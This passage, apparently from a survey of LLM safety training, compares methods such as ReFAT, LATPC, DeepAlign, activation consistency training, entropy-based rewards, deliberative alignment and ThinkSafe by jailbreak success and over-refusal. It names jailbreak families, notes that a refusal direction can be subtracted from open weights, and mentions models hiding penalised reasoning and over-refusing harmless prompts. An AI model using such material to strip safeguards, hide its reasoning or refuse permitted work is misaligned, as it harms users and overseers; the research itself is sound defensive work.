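Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT) replaces the slow inner search with a subtraction. Erasing the refusal direction makes a model comply, so ReFAT erases it from the hidden states of harmful requests and trains the model to refuse without it. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) recomputes the direction every four training steps from 32 sampled instructions, which matters because the direction may move as the weights change.

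Yi and colleagues developed this idea into LATPC. At each layer, they take the difference between the hidden states of a harmful and a harmless request, for many pairs, and average it to get a vector D. They then keep only the components of D that vary least from pair to pair, on the grounds that these separate the two kinds of request most consistently. The attack during training is

h′ = h − λ (M ⊙ D)

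where M is 1 for the components they keep and 0 for the rest, ⊙ multiplies component by component, and λ sets the strength. The loss is a weighted sum of −log π(refusal | h′) on harmful requests and the usual supervised loss on harmless ones. The data were 5,000 requests of each kind from the circuit-breaker collection, with 128 OR-Bench prompts added to limit over-refusal.

That wasn't enough. Yi and colleagues plotted the hidden states before and after this training. Before it, harmless prompts that sound harmful lay among the ordinary harmless ones. Afterwards, they had moved between the harmless and harmful prompts, as the margin in the example above would suggest.

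They corrected this drift with a calibration step that runs only at inference. At each layer, a linear classifier uses the hidden state h to estimate the probability that a prompt only sounds harmful, σ(W · h + b). If that probability exceeds a small threshold P₀, the step shifts h along W just enough to lower the probability to P₀. For example, a score W · h + b of 2 gives a probability of 88%. If W has length 4 and P₀ is 1%, which corresponds to a score of −4.6, the shift is (−4.6 − 2)/4 = −1.65.

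Calibration lowered the share of OR-Bench prompts that the trained models refused from 52.3% to 36.2% for Llama-3-8B, from 83.1% to 45.0% for Mistral-7B, and from 48.5% to 33.1% for Gemma-7B. In their main comparison, Yi and colleagues report 26.2% for the calibrated Llama model and don't explain the difference. All these rates are well above those of the untrained models, which were 10.0% for Llama, 22.5% for Mistral and 13.1% for Gemma. The next table shows the main comparison for Llama-3-8B, with attack success rates on HarmBench requests.

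| Training | Human-written jailbreaks | GPTFuzzer | PAIR | OR-Bench refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 6.3% | 62.4% | 10.0% |
| Refusal training | 2.5% | 3.8% | 40.3% | 18.6% |
| LAT with a target answer | 0.0% | 6.3% | 11.3% | 44.6% |
| ReFAT | 0.7% | 0.0% | 23.9% | 29.2% |
| LATPC, calibrated | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 26.2% |

MMLU scores hardly changed for any of the methods. LATPC has the best balance among the methods that modify hidden states, but models given plain refusal training refused fewer harmless prompts.

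The calibration also has a design weakness, because its classifier learned to tell prompts that only sound harmful from ordinary harmless ones without ever seeing a harmful request. A harmful request could easily score high too, and the software would then push its hidden state towards the harmless side. Under the strongest attack in the study, adding the calibration made Mistral easier to break and Llama much harder. The Llama result is odder, since the calibration is meant only to reduce refusals, and it suggests that the calibration does something Yi and colleagues didn't design it to do.

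### Recovering after a harmful opening

All the perturbations in LAT act on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues instead studied what happens after the model has started a harmful answer. In principle, harm should be easier for the model to detect at that point, because the answer itself contains it, however well the prompt was disguised.

To test this on Llama-3-8B, they rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with similar wording and wrapped both versions in the same jailbreak. One of the jailbreaks, Code Attack, presents the request as a program to complete. They then trained a linear probe for each layer and position in the answers. The probes got worse at telling harmful from harmless once the answers started to contain real harmful information. At the end of the prompt, probes were almost perfect on undisguised requests and about 80% accurate on disguised ones.

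In *Any-Depth Alignment*, by contrast, separation improved as the harmful answer grew. That work read the hidden states at special tokens inserted into the answer, while Zhang and colleagues read them at the answer's own tokens. The two results can both be right if ordinary tokens mostly carry information for continuing the text, while the start of a new turn causes the model to evaluate everything before it. In that case, the information is still available in the network, but the model doesn't use it while writing.

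Their method, DeepAlign, trains on a spliced text: a harmful request, the first t tokens of a harmful answer, and then a safe answer. For a request to write a phishing email, the safe answer might explain how to write an email warning colleagues about phishing. The model being trained wrote these answers itself, in response to the harmless rewrites, and a safety classifier filtered them. For each token, the original model supplies two hidden states, s from the harmless request and its answer, and u from the spliced text. The detoxify loss is

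−α cos(h, s − u) on the last k tokens of the harmful opening

−β cos(h, s − u) on the safe answer

where h is the trained model's hidden state on the spliced text. A retain loss, −cos(h, s), applies to the harmless conversations. Training updates layers 21 to 30 of 32, and the loss reads the output of the last layer.

DeepAlign does give the hidden state h a target direction, s − u, where s is the original model's state when it writes the safe answer and u is the harmful state. This target is slightly strange because it differs from the direction of s itself. For example, if s = (3, 1) and u = (1, 2), then s − u = (2, −1). The cosine with this direction is 0 for u and only 0.71 for s, so the loss keeps falling as h moves well past the direction of s, until h points along (2, −1). Zhang and colleagues suspect that this explains why about 0.5% of the trained model's answers contain nonsense.

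| Llama-3-8B | Before | DeepAlign | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, Code Attack | 89.8% | 0.0% | 45.2% |
| ASR, DRA (disguised and reassembled requests) | 93.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ASR, CipherChat (encoded requests) | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OR-Bench refusals | 11.9% | 10.1% | 53.7% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 30.1% | 29.6% | 29.9% |

DeepAlign is the only method here that lowered refusals on OR-Bench, plausibly because its examples always train the model to find something harmless and relevant to write about rather than refuse.

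Both parts of the direction s − u are necessary. Code Attack succeeded 53.5% of the time when training only pulled hidden states towards s, and 13.3% when it only pushed them away from u. When training left out the tokens of the harmful opening, the rate was 86.2%, almost as high as before training. Without the retain loss, the model wrote only nonsense, so all three attacks in the ablation had a success rate of 0%, and the model's win rate on AlpacaEval was also 0%.

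It is harder to tell how much of this is due to hidden states. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to give the safe answers to harmful requests without a loss on hidden states. Code Attack succeeded 63.8% of the time against that model, compared with 87.7% when they fine-tuned on refusals. But the model's training data did not include harmful openings followed by safe continuations, and Qi and colleagues had already shown that such examples help without a loss on hidden states. The comparison still needed is a model trained on DeepAlign's spliced texts with a loss on the tokens alone.

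### Matching a disguised request to the plain one

A model often refuses a plain request but answers the same request in disguise. Consistency training uses the model's own behaviour on the plain version as the target for the disguised one, so nobody has to write a refusal or label a hidden state. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of doing this in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*.

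Bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT, is output-only. The model answers the plain request, and supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to give that answer to the disguised one. Activation consistency training, or ACT, uses no answers at all. Its loss is

average of ‖h(disguised) − o(plain)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens that both prompts share at their end. Here o is the hidden state of the original model, which stays fixed.

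Irpan and colleagues first tested whether matching hidden states would help if training could match them perfectly. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's wrong answer, and replaced the hidden states of a leading question with those of a neutral one. Gemma 2 2B then avoided the wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Replacing the states in a single layer gave only 65%, so their loss covers all layers. Matching every prompt token made training unstable, so they matched only the tokens at the end that both prompts share.

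For jailbreaks, they built disguised versions of HarmBench requests and kept those where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. This left between 830 and 1,330 pairs per model. Without this filter, the same loss could make a model consistently unsafe. The table gives each model's ASR on ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests to which they applied jailbreaks, and the share it answered of 105 WildJailbreak prompts that look suspicious but are harmless.

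| Model | ASR before | ASR, ACT | ASR, BCT | Answered before | Answered, ACT | Answered, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% | 95.2% | 93.3% | 92.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% | 93.3% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% | 98.1% | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 97.1% | 100.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |

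Output-only training stopped more jailbreaks than ACT on every model, often by a wide margin. Models trained with ACT refused fewer harmless prompts in every case, but a method that changes a model less will usually do less damage too. Irpan and colleagues write that they had wrongly expected ACT either to fail or to be clearly better.

BCT and ACT lead to different solutions. In sycophancy experiments with Gemma 3 4B, BCT increased the distance between the hidden states of the two prompts while making the answers agree. ACT reduced that distance but barely improved the loss on the answer tokens. Combining them on Gemini gave an average ASR of 6.6%, no better than the 5.7% from BCT alone, perhaps because BCT's gradient was much larger than ACT's.

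### Consistency training on reasoning models

With a reasoning model, BCT has to teach a whole reasoning trace, which may run to thousands of tokens, while ACT's targets stay at the same token positions. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) tested both methods on five reasoning models.

The disguised prompts are complete rewrites, so they share no wording with the plain request. The two share only the chat template, meaning the markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's, and the first tokens of the reasoning section. These make up about six tokens, so in a model with 32 layers each pair supplies 192 target vectors. The loss sums the squared distances to these targets, and a second term of the same form keeps the hidden states on ordinary harmless prompts close to their original values.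 Each model trained on only 100 pairs and 100 harmless prompts. The program computes the targets once and stores them, so each training step needs only one forward and backward pass through the disguised prompt.

The table gives the ASR on 98 held-out requests, each with one fixed jailbreak, and accuracy on MMLU.

| Model | ASR before | ASR, ACT | ASR, BCT | MMLU before | MMLU, ACT | MMLU, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
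| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 2.4% | 51.0% | 60.9% | 57.4% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 80.3% | 75.0% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% | 11.2% | 14.3% | 69.6% | 66.9% | 69.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 75.9% | 70.1% | 73.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 83.1% | 75.2% | 80.7% |

ACT did much better than BCT on the two Qwen3 models. On the other three, the methods differed by four or five requests at most, and BCT was ahead on two of them. ACT lowered MMLU scores more on every model, by 2.7 to 7.9 points compared with 0.4 to 2.4 for BCT. Some of that drop may come from models that never finished reasoning, since those answers were scored as wrong. MMLU is the only measure of usefulness for the models trained against jailbreaks, so it isn't known whether ACT kept the low rate of over-refusal that Irpan and colleagues found.

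Longer outputs could explain why the ranking changed, but so could differences in training. Shah and colleagues tuned ACT for each model, looking for the largest change that left the model's text intact, and trained it for up to 70 passes through the data. They used nearly the same BCT settings for every model, and most BCT runs lasted four to six passes. In the earlier study, Irpan and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both methods and chose the versions that best balanced safety against over-refusal. ACT's larger drop in MMLU score also fits with it having been trained harder in the later study. A fair test would compare the two methods at the same loss of usefulness.

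Shah and colleagues replaced the trained model's reasoning with a trace in which the untrained model had decided to comply, then let the trained model write the answer. After ACT, all five reasoning models refused at least 98% of the time. After BCT, most of them often went along with the trace. Qwen3-8B trained with ACT refused all 82 prompts even when its answer had been started with a harmful first sentence. This refusal is far deeper than the kind Qi and colleagues described, though the loss was applied to only about six tokens, all before the first word of reasoning. This is probably because every later token can attend to those six, so a decision recorded there stays available however the text continues.

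That decision is also simple enough to reproduce with one direction per layer. Shah and colleagues computed each direction by subtracting the untrained Qwen3-8B's hidden states from the ACT model's at the shared tokens, then averaging the differences over the training jailbreaks. They added these directions to the untrained model's hidden states, or subtracted them from the ACT model's, at increasing strength.

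| Strength | Untrained model, direction added: jailbreaks refused | ACT model, direction subtracted: jailbreaks refused | Untrained model, direction added: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 61.2% | 58.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 1.2% | 20.7% |

At a strength of 5, the direction made the model refuse most jailbreaks and no harmless prompts. In Qwen3-1.7B the exchange was just as complete, but the model also refused 56.1% of harmless prompts. The other three models showed only part of the effect. For the Qwen3 models at least, ACT seems to restore the refusal direction that the disguise had suppressed, and anyone with the weights can remove it again by subtracting it.

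### What each loss changes and what it holds fixed

| Method | What it changes on harmful text | What it holds fixed on harmless text | Output-only run on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Turns hidden states away from their original direction | The hidden states themselves | None |
| LAT | Makes refusals survive tampering; hidden states are free | Next-token probabilities, through a KL penalty (Llama-3) | Refusal training |
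| LATPC | As LAT, with part of the refusal direction removed | Nothing exactly; it keeps training on ordinary answers | Not clearly matched |
| DeepAlign | Turns hidden states after a harmful opening towards safe ones | The direction of hidden states, but not their length | None |
| ACT | Moves a few tokens' hidden states to those of the plain request | Hidden states at the same few tokens (Shah and colleagues) | BCT |

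The target limits what a method can achieve. ACT can at best make a model treat a disguised request like a plain one, so it doesn't help with harmful requests that the model already answers when asked directly. Circuit breakers and DeepAlign don't require a model that already refuses harmful requests, but they do need a collection of harmful answers. Circuit breakers protected less well against kinds of harm missing from that collection.

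The terms for harmless text likewise protect only the prompts in the harmless set and others that produce similar hidden states. Most of these sets consist mainly of ordinary conversations, which may be why MT-Bench and MMLU scores often held up while refusals on OR-Bench doubled or quadrupled. DeepAlign's harmless set consists of harmful requests made harmless with as few changes as possible, so it covers the kind of prompt that the other methods over-refuse.

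The last column of the table matters more than the size of any improvement in judging whether hidden states add something to output-only training. LAT beat refusal training on the same data, but it used nine times the computation and included a second attack on the embeddings. ACT did worse than BCT on all five models in one study and better on three of five in the other.

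## Confidence and written reasoning as training signals

Training can also use a model's confidence in the tokens it generates, or the reasoning it writes before it answers. Neither requires a probe or a target for the hidden states, because the model already computes next-token probabilities when it generates an answer, and a person or a text classifier can read the reasoning.

### Rewarding a model for being sure

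Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning, or SIRL, rewards a model for answering confidently and never checks whether the answer is safe. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAFETY INSTINCTS*, measured confidence by entropy. At position t of an answer, the entropy is

H_t = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and P(v) is the probability the model gives that token after the text so far. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.98 and another 0.02, the entropy is 0.10. If it splits its probability evenly among four tokens, the entropy is 1.39. The reward for an answer of T tokens is

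r = −(H_1 + H_2 + … + H_T) / T

and GRPO uses it like any other reward. This is a borderline case of output-only training. The reward ignores the inner layers, but two models that write the same answer can earn different rewards for it.

The method relies on an observation about models already trained to refuse harmful requests. Shen and colleagues ran 1,000 jailbreak attempts on four such models and compared the average entropy of safe and harmful answers.

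| Model | Safe answers | Harmful answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 0.684 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.490 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.502 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.365 |

The entropies of safe and harmful answers overlap considerably. If both were normally distributed, the reported effect sizes would mean that a random safe answer has lower entropy than a random harmful one about 76% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 66% for Llama-3.2-3B. Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to refusal training, which repeats a few stock phrases until the model predicts each next word with near certainty. Entropy was lowest for words such as "I cannot" and "illegal" and highest for words such as "Sure" and "steps".

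The training set was the first 20,000 prompts of PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, without its answers or labels. The model wrote four answers to each prompt. The reported results come from step 30, after training on about 15,000 prompts in batches of 512.

The table compares SIRL with DPO on labelled pairs and with reinforcement learning from a separate safety reward model (RM). The defence success rate (DSR) covers JailbreakBench's 100 requests under 20 attacks. The AlpacaEval score compares each trained model's answers with those of the untrained model, which scores 50.

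| Model | DSR before | DSR, DPO | DSR, RM | DSR, SIRL | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, RM | AlpacaEval, SIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.3% | 98.2% | 87.8% | 99.1% | 31.7 | 52.4 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.6% | 98.1% | 96.0% | 100.0% | 45.9 | 52.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 97.5% | 93.0% | 98.7% | 35.1 | 52.3 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% | 96.0% | 90.4% | 99.9% | 45.9 | 56.3 | 47.7 |

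On Llama-3.1-8B, SIRL successfully defends against about 18 more prompts out of 2,000 than DPO does. The difference on AlpacaEval is much larger, but confidence may not be the reason, because the models trained with a reward model also kept their AlpacaEval scores. SIRL and reward-model training both use answers that the model writes itself, while DPO used answers from the dataset.

The attack prompts were written against the untrained Llama-3.1-8B, so this is a static test. Search attacks run directly against the trained models were more successful on Qwen. One scoring method was phrase matching, which favors a training method that rewards stock phrases. However, two language models used as judges also ranked SIRL first, so the ranking doesn't depend on phrase matching.

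### A reward that is blind to content

Shen and colleagues tested other rewards on Llama-3.1-8B, which had a defence success rate of 84.3% before training. With random rewards the rate was 85.2%, so GRPO alone doesn't explain SIRL's improvement. Rewarding high entropy lowered the rate to 72.1% and reduced the model's mathematics score from 49.0 to 45.3. Rewarding low perplexity, a measure based only on the probabilities of the tokens the model writes, raised the rate to 98.7%, almost as high as with SIRL.

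None of these rewards depends on what the answer says. Suppose a model writes two refusals to a harmful request, with average entropies of 0.3 and 0.5, and two harmful answers, with 1.1 and 1.3. The advantages are +1.21, +0.73, −0.73 and −1.21, so training strengthens the refusals. If a better jailbreak instead produces four harmful answers, with entropies of 0.9, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.3, the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and training strengthens the most confident harmful answer. A safety classifier would have given all four the same low reward, so training would not have strengthened any of them.

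SIRL therefore depends on earlier refusal training to put enough confident refusals among the samples, and would have little to amplify in a model that had never learned to refuse. Its reward also doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A stock refusal to list the health benefits of yoga would probably have lower entropy than any actual list, because the list can be written in many ways. If the model sampled such a refusal, it would probably get a higher reward than a list would.

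The choice of prompts, the KL penalty and early stopping limit how much this training weakens the model's other abilities and makes it refuse harmless questions. With a KL weight of 0.0001, the defence success rate reached 99.7%, but the model lost 5.6 points on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and 3.7 on a programming test. A weight of 0.01 limited the rate to 93.6%. The main runs used 0.001. Mathematics scores rose early in training, then fell as the model became more conservative and occasionally refused harmless questions. Shen and colleagues stopped at step 30 for this reason, but they report no over-refusal benchmark, so it isn't clear how much the model was over-refusing by then.

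Selecting for confidence can also make outputs less safe. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, fine-tuned chat models on safety reasoning written by stronger models, then sampled eight outputs per prompt and kept one. Choosing the output with the lowest perplexity raised the attack success rate on three benchmarks by 8% to 32% relative to a single sample. Choosing by self-certainty, another measure of confidence, raised it by 46% to 87%. SIRL, by contrast, made one of the same models, Qwen2.5-7B, much safer by rewarding confidence.

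Shen and colleagues' explanation suggests why. If confidence reflects how much practice a model has had with a kind of answer, it favours refusals in a model trained heavily on stock refusals. A model that has only just learned to reason about safety may still have had more practice at complying. Before using confidence as a reward, a developer would have to check whether the model is more confident when it refuses or when it complies, and that check requires the safety labels that SIRL was meant to avoid.

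### Teaching the rules: deliberative alignment

Work on safety reasoning draws heavily on deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI developed for its o1 model. Developers had already used written safety rules to label answers, but they had not trained the model on the rules themselves. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how to teach a model the text of the rules and how to apply them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) identifies the method as the first to align reasoning models with curated reasoning traces.

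1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. They put the rules for the relevant kind of request in the system prompt, and a model writes reasoning that refers to them, followed by an answer.
3. A reward model that also has the rules scores these outputs, and the program keeps the good ones.
4. The program deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining text. To reproduce the reasoning, the model now has to recall the rules from memory.
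5. In reinforcement learning, the model answers new prompts, and the reward model, again with access to the rules, scores the answers.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only the output and has no access to the reasoning. BlueDot's *Deliberative alignment*, an explainer from an organisation that teaches AI safety, says this is because penalising bad thoughts can teach a model to hide them. Only the fine-tuning in step 4 trains the reasoning directly.

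In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a question about hiding payments from the police by shifting every letter 13 places. In its reasoning, the model decodes the question, identifies the attempt to get around the rules, and recalls the policy on illicit behaviour. It then refuses. The harm is readable only after decoding, so a model that had learned refusal only as a fixed opening could not have detected it.

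OpenAI found that o1 resisted StrongREJECT jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while refusing fewer of the harmless prompts in XSTest. The comparison doesn't show how much the training method contributed, since o1 differed from those models in many other ways. The blogger thezvi adds in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people designed the jailbreaks to beat models without this training, so attacks aimed at the reasoning itself might work better.

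Pathmanathan and Huang ran more controlled experiments on the fine-tuning stage, using seven reasoning models as teachers and six smaller chat models as students, with Llama Guard 3 filtering the teachers' outputs. Larger teachers wrote safer training examples but didn't reliably produce safer students. Traces from a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters cut the general performance of a 14-billion-parameter student by 48% to 57%.

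The students also applied their training inconsistently. For many of the requests where a single sample was unsafe, more than half of eight samples were safe. Reinforcement learning could help, because GRPO can learn from a group with both safe and unsafe answers. But some of the inconsistency remained in the students trained with GRPO.

### What counts as a good step

Deliberative alignment judges whole outputs. Other methods attach a label to each step of the reasoning, and they differ in what that label means.

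*Reasoning-to-Defend* labels reasoning steps by their content. The model first marks its own steps, but most of these marks are "rethink", so a safety classifier relabels the steps more precisely. A contrastive loss then raises the probability of the correct mark relative to the opposite one. This loss rewards the model for recognising an unsafe step after writing it, so it affects the content of the next step only indirectly.

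*STAIR* (2025) labels a reasoning step according to the outputs it leads to. The model first learns to write its reasoning in a fixed structure, using data that covers both helpfulness and safety. A safety-informed version of Monte Carlo tree search then explores different continuations of the reasoning, and the model improves over several rounds of training on the results. In this kind of search, the value of a step is roughly the average score of the finished outputs that include it.

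Suppose someone asks for a phishing email as part of a novel. One possible reasoning step is "It's fiction, so the content is harmless", and another is "The email would work just as well outside the novel". Each step's value is the fraction of its continuations that are safe, so if 1 of 8 is safe after the first step and 7 of 8 are safe after the second, the values are 0.125 and 0.875. No one has to judge whether either sentence is sound. The search also penalises a step that reads well but tends to lead to unsafe outputs. The method requires a lot of generation, since each value needs several complete outputs.

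In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a snowball effect, in which a small error in the reasoning grows over later steps until the model either complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. A classifier that reads each step alone might miss the small error, which is a reason to consider where a step leads. AdvChain fine-tunes models on adversarial reasoning traces. Zhu and colleagues report that this makes the models more robust to jailbreaks and to attacks that hijack the reasoning, and less prone to over-refusal, with no loss of reasoning ability.

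*SafeKey* (2025) adds a hidden-state signal to training on written reasoning. It fine-tunes a model on the 1,000 reasoning traces of STAR-1. A larger model wrote these traces given safety policies, and a language model selected them. The traces tend to contain a key sentence, soon after the model restates the request, where the reasoning turns towards safety. SafeKey trains two small classifiers to predict whether the request is safe from the hidden states just before that sentence. One uses the states of the restatement alone, and the other uses those of both the request and the restatement. SafeKey also trains the model to write the key sentence from its restatement with the request masked.

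Each addition improved safety in SafeKey's own tests. The choice of tokens also mattered, since averaging the hidden states of all tokens gave the worst results. This fits the earlier evidence that a probe can miss a signal present at only a few tokens.

### Reasoning in the model's own words

Training on reasoning traces from a larger teacher may make a model safer but worse at other tasks. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *THINKSAFE* that the decline comes less from the teacher's size than from how differently the teacher and student write. Their method has the student write its own safety reasoning.

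A frozen copy of the student receives harmful prompts with an added instruction, such as "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt.", and harmless prompts without one. Llama Guard 3 classifies each output as a whole, with no labels for individual steps, and unsafe outputs are discarded. The student then trains on the remaining outputs, with the instruction removed from the prompts.

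Lee and colleagues justify this with a result about KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Let p be the student's original distribution over outputs, α the share of those outputs that the filter accepts, and p⁺ the distribution of the accepted ones. For any training distribution r that contains only acceptable outputs,

KL(r, p) = −log α + KL(r, p⁺)

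The first term is the smallest KL divergence from the student that a target with only safe outputs can have. The second is zero only if r is p⁺, so the student's own safe outputs are the least disruptive target. For example, suppose the student responds to a harmful request with refusal A 6% of the time, refusal B 2% of the time and a harmful answer otherwise. Then α is 0.08, and p⁺ gives A a probability of 0.75 and B 0.25. The total divergence is 2.53 for p⁺ and 3.91 for a teacher that always writes B.

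The student rarely writes a safe output to such a prompt on its own, so it needs the added instruction. The instruction can change the balance between A and B, which adds some divergence. The method moves the student less than a teacher would only if this extra divergence is smaller than the teacher's. Lee and colleagues also note that low divergence doesn't guarantee good performance.

The ThinkSafe paper compares its method with others on seven models. SafeChain trains on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. DirectRefusal puts a fixed trace before each refusal, so the model learns to refuse without reasoning. The table shows the average share of harmful answers across HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. The reasoning score is the average across four mathematics and science benchmarks.

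| Method | Qwen3-8B, harmful | Qwen3-8B, XSTest refusals | Qwen3-8B, reasoning | DeepSeek 8B, harmful | DeepSeek 8B, XSTest refusals | DeepSeek 8B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0% | 0.4% | 76.1% | 52.0% | 0.4% | 67.7% |
| DirectRefusal | 18.1% | 37.6% | 78.0% | 21.9% | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| SafeChain | 38.9% | 1.2% | 78.7% | 44.4% | 1.6% | 64.1% |
| STAR-1 | 18.3% | 6.8% | 78.6% | 14.1% | 12.0% | 64.5% |
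| SafeKey | 20.2% | 8.8% | 78.9% | 25.1% | 8.0% | 62.9% |
| ThinkSafe | 5.6% | 1.2% | 78.4% | 24.9% | 1.6% | 67.6% |

On the DeepSeek model, every method except ThinkSafe lowered the reasoning score by at least three points, but STAR-1 was clearly safer than ThinkSafe. On Qwen3-8B, none of the methods lowered the reasoning score, and SafeChain made the model less safe than before training. Llama Guard 3 both filtered ThinkSafe's training data and judged the answers, so some of ThinkSafe's advantage may come from learning to produce answers that this classifier labels safe.

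Lee and colleagues also removed the reasoning from the refusals in the training data while leaving it in the harmless examples. They measured safety with an average of the three harmful rates and XSTest refusals, where lower is better. On the DeepSeek 8B model, this average rose from 19.1% to 33.7%, and the reasoning score fell to 64.1%. Written safety reasoning in the training data usually helped, but the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, did slightly better without it, with its safety average improving from 29.6% to 27.0%. The survey mentioned above also describes work in which simple reasoning traces made models about as safe as elaborate ones did.

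ThinkSafe also tests GRPO, with the same classifier as the reward, and on-policy self-distillation on Qwen3-0.6B. In self-distillation, the student writes an output and a frozen copy of the model supplies target probabilities for every token. The frozen copy sees the refusal instruction when the prompt is harmful. The ThinkSafe variant with a KL loss trains the model to match the original model's probabilities on harmless prompts.

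| Method | Safety average (lower is better) | Reasoning | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2% | 45.0% | |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with KL loss | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.45 |

GRPO did worst on safety despite taking seven times as long as ThinkSafe, perhaps because a model that complies with most harmful prompts produces few groups that GRPO can learn from. The added instruction solves this problem by making safe samples common. Without it, filtering barely changed the safety average on Qwen3-8B, which went from 19.6% to 21.3%. That version kept a prompt only if all five sampled answers were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing this filter, while one it answers safely 30% of the time has a 0.2% chance, so the filter mostly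 kept prompts that the model already handled well.

### A safety check before the answer

Safe Trigger, from Miao, Li and colleagues' *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;* (2026), leaves the model's original reasoning unchanged and adds a passage of safety analysis after it, before the answer. To motivate the method, Miao and colleagues showed the model requests that had produced harmful answers, along with its own reasoning, and asked it to assess the safety of both. DeepSeek 8B recognised the risk in 82.0% of its failures on AdvBench and 44.8% of those on WildJailbreak.

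Those rates come from asking the model directly about safety, which makes it more likely to find a problem. Miao and colleagues don't report how often the model wrongly flagged harmless requests when asked the same question. For Qwen3-8B, some of the rates also come from very few failures, such as its 60% on AdvBench, which is about six requests out of a total of ten.

In the first stage of training, the model writes the analysis itself when prompted to. The analysis covers whether the request is risky and whether the reasoning took this into account, and ends with advice for the answer. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to produce the analysis without the prompt. The 30,000 examples are split equally among harmless requests, harmful requests and jailbreaks. The harmless examples have no analysis, so that the model learns when to skip it.

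The second stage uses DPO on 20,000 jailbreaks. The model writes four outputs for each, and a reward function scores them using four yes-or-no labels: whether the answer is safe, whether the analysis is present, whether the reasoning considered safety sufficiently, and whether the analysis is thorough. The reward is

- w_a, plus 1 for sufficient reasoning and 1 for thorough analysis, if the answer is safe and the analysis is present
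- w_b if the answer is safe and the analysis is missing
- w_c if the answer is unsafe and the analysis is present
- 0 if the answer is unsafe and the analysis is missing

with w_a > w_b > w_c. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, a safe answer after good reasoning and analysis earns 5, and one after poor reasoning and analysis earns 3. The best and worst outputs become a preference pair if their scores differ enough. The reward thus always ranks a safe answer above an unsafe one, which CRAFT's reward may fail to do if its consistency weight is large. Miao and colleagues don't name the judge that assigned the four labels.

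Averaged over four models, the share of harmful answers to jailbreaks fell from 27.2% to 11.7% after fine-tuning and to 7.8% after DPO. Refusals on XSTest (3.5% to 3.6%) and the average score on three general benchmarks (0.765 to 0.764) hardly changed. Those benchmarks cover science questions, reading comprehension and common sense, so they might miss a loss on harder mathematics. The effect varied widely between models. On WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training jailbreaks, the rate fell from 32.5% to 1.5% for DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model but only from 35.4% to 27.1% for Qwen3-32B.

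Comparisons between these methods are less reliable than they appear in the tables. Lee et al. and Miao et al. both retrained the DeepSeek 8B model with STAR-1 and with SafePath, which teaches a model to begin its reasoning with a short sentence about safety. Both used Llama Guard 3 to judge answers on WildJailbreak.

| DeepSeek 8B on WildJailbreak | Lee and colleagues | Miao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
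| Before training | 49.7% | 49.9% |
| STAR-1 | 17.6% | 39.2% |
| SafePath | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The two papers report similar results for the untrained model but rank the two methods in opposite order. Their evaluations must be similar, so the rankings probably differ because each group trained the models differently. A new method's lead over a competitor is therefore weak evidence when its developers retrained that competitor themselves. Its improvement over the untrained model is more informative.

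### Does the reasoning determine the answer?

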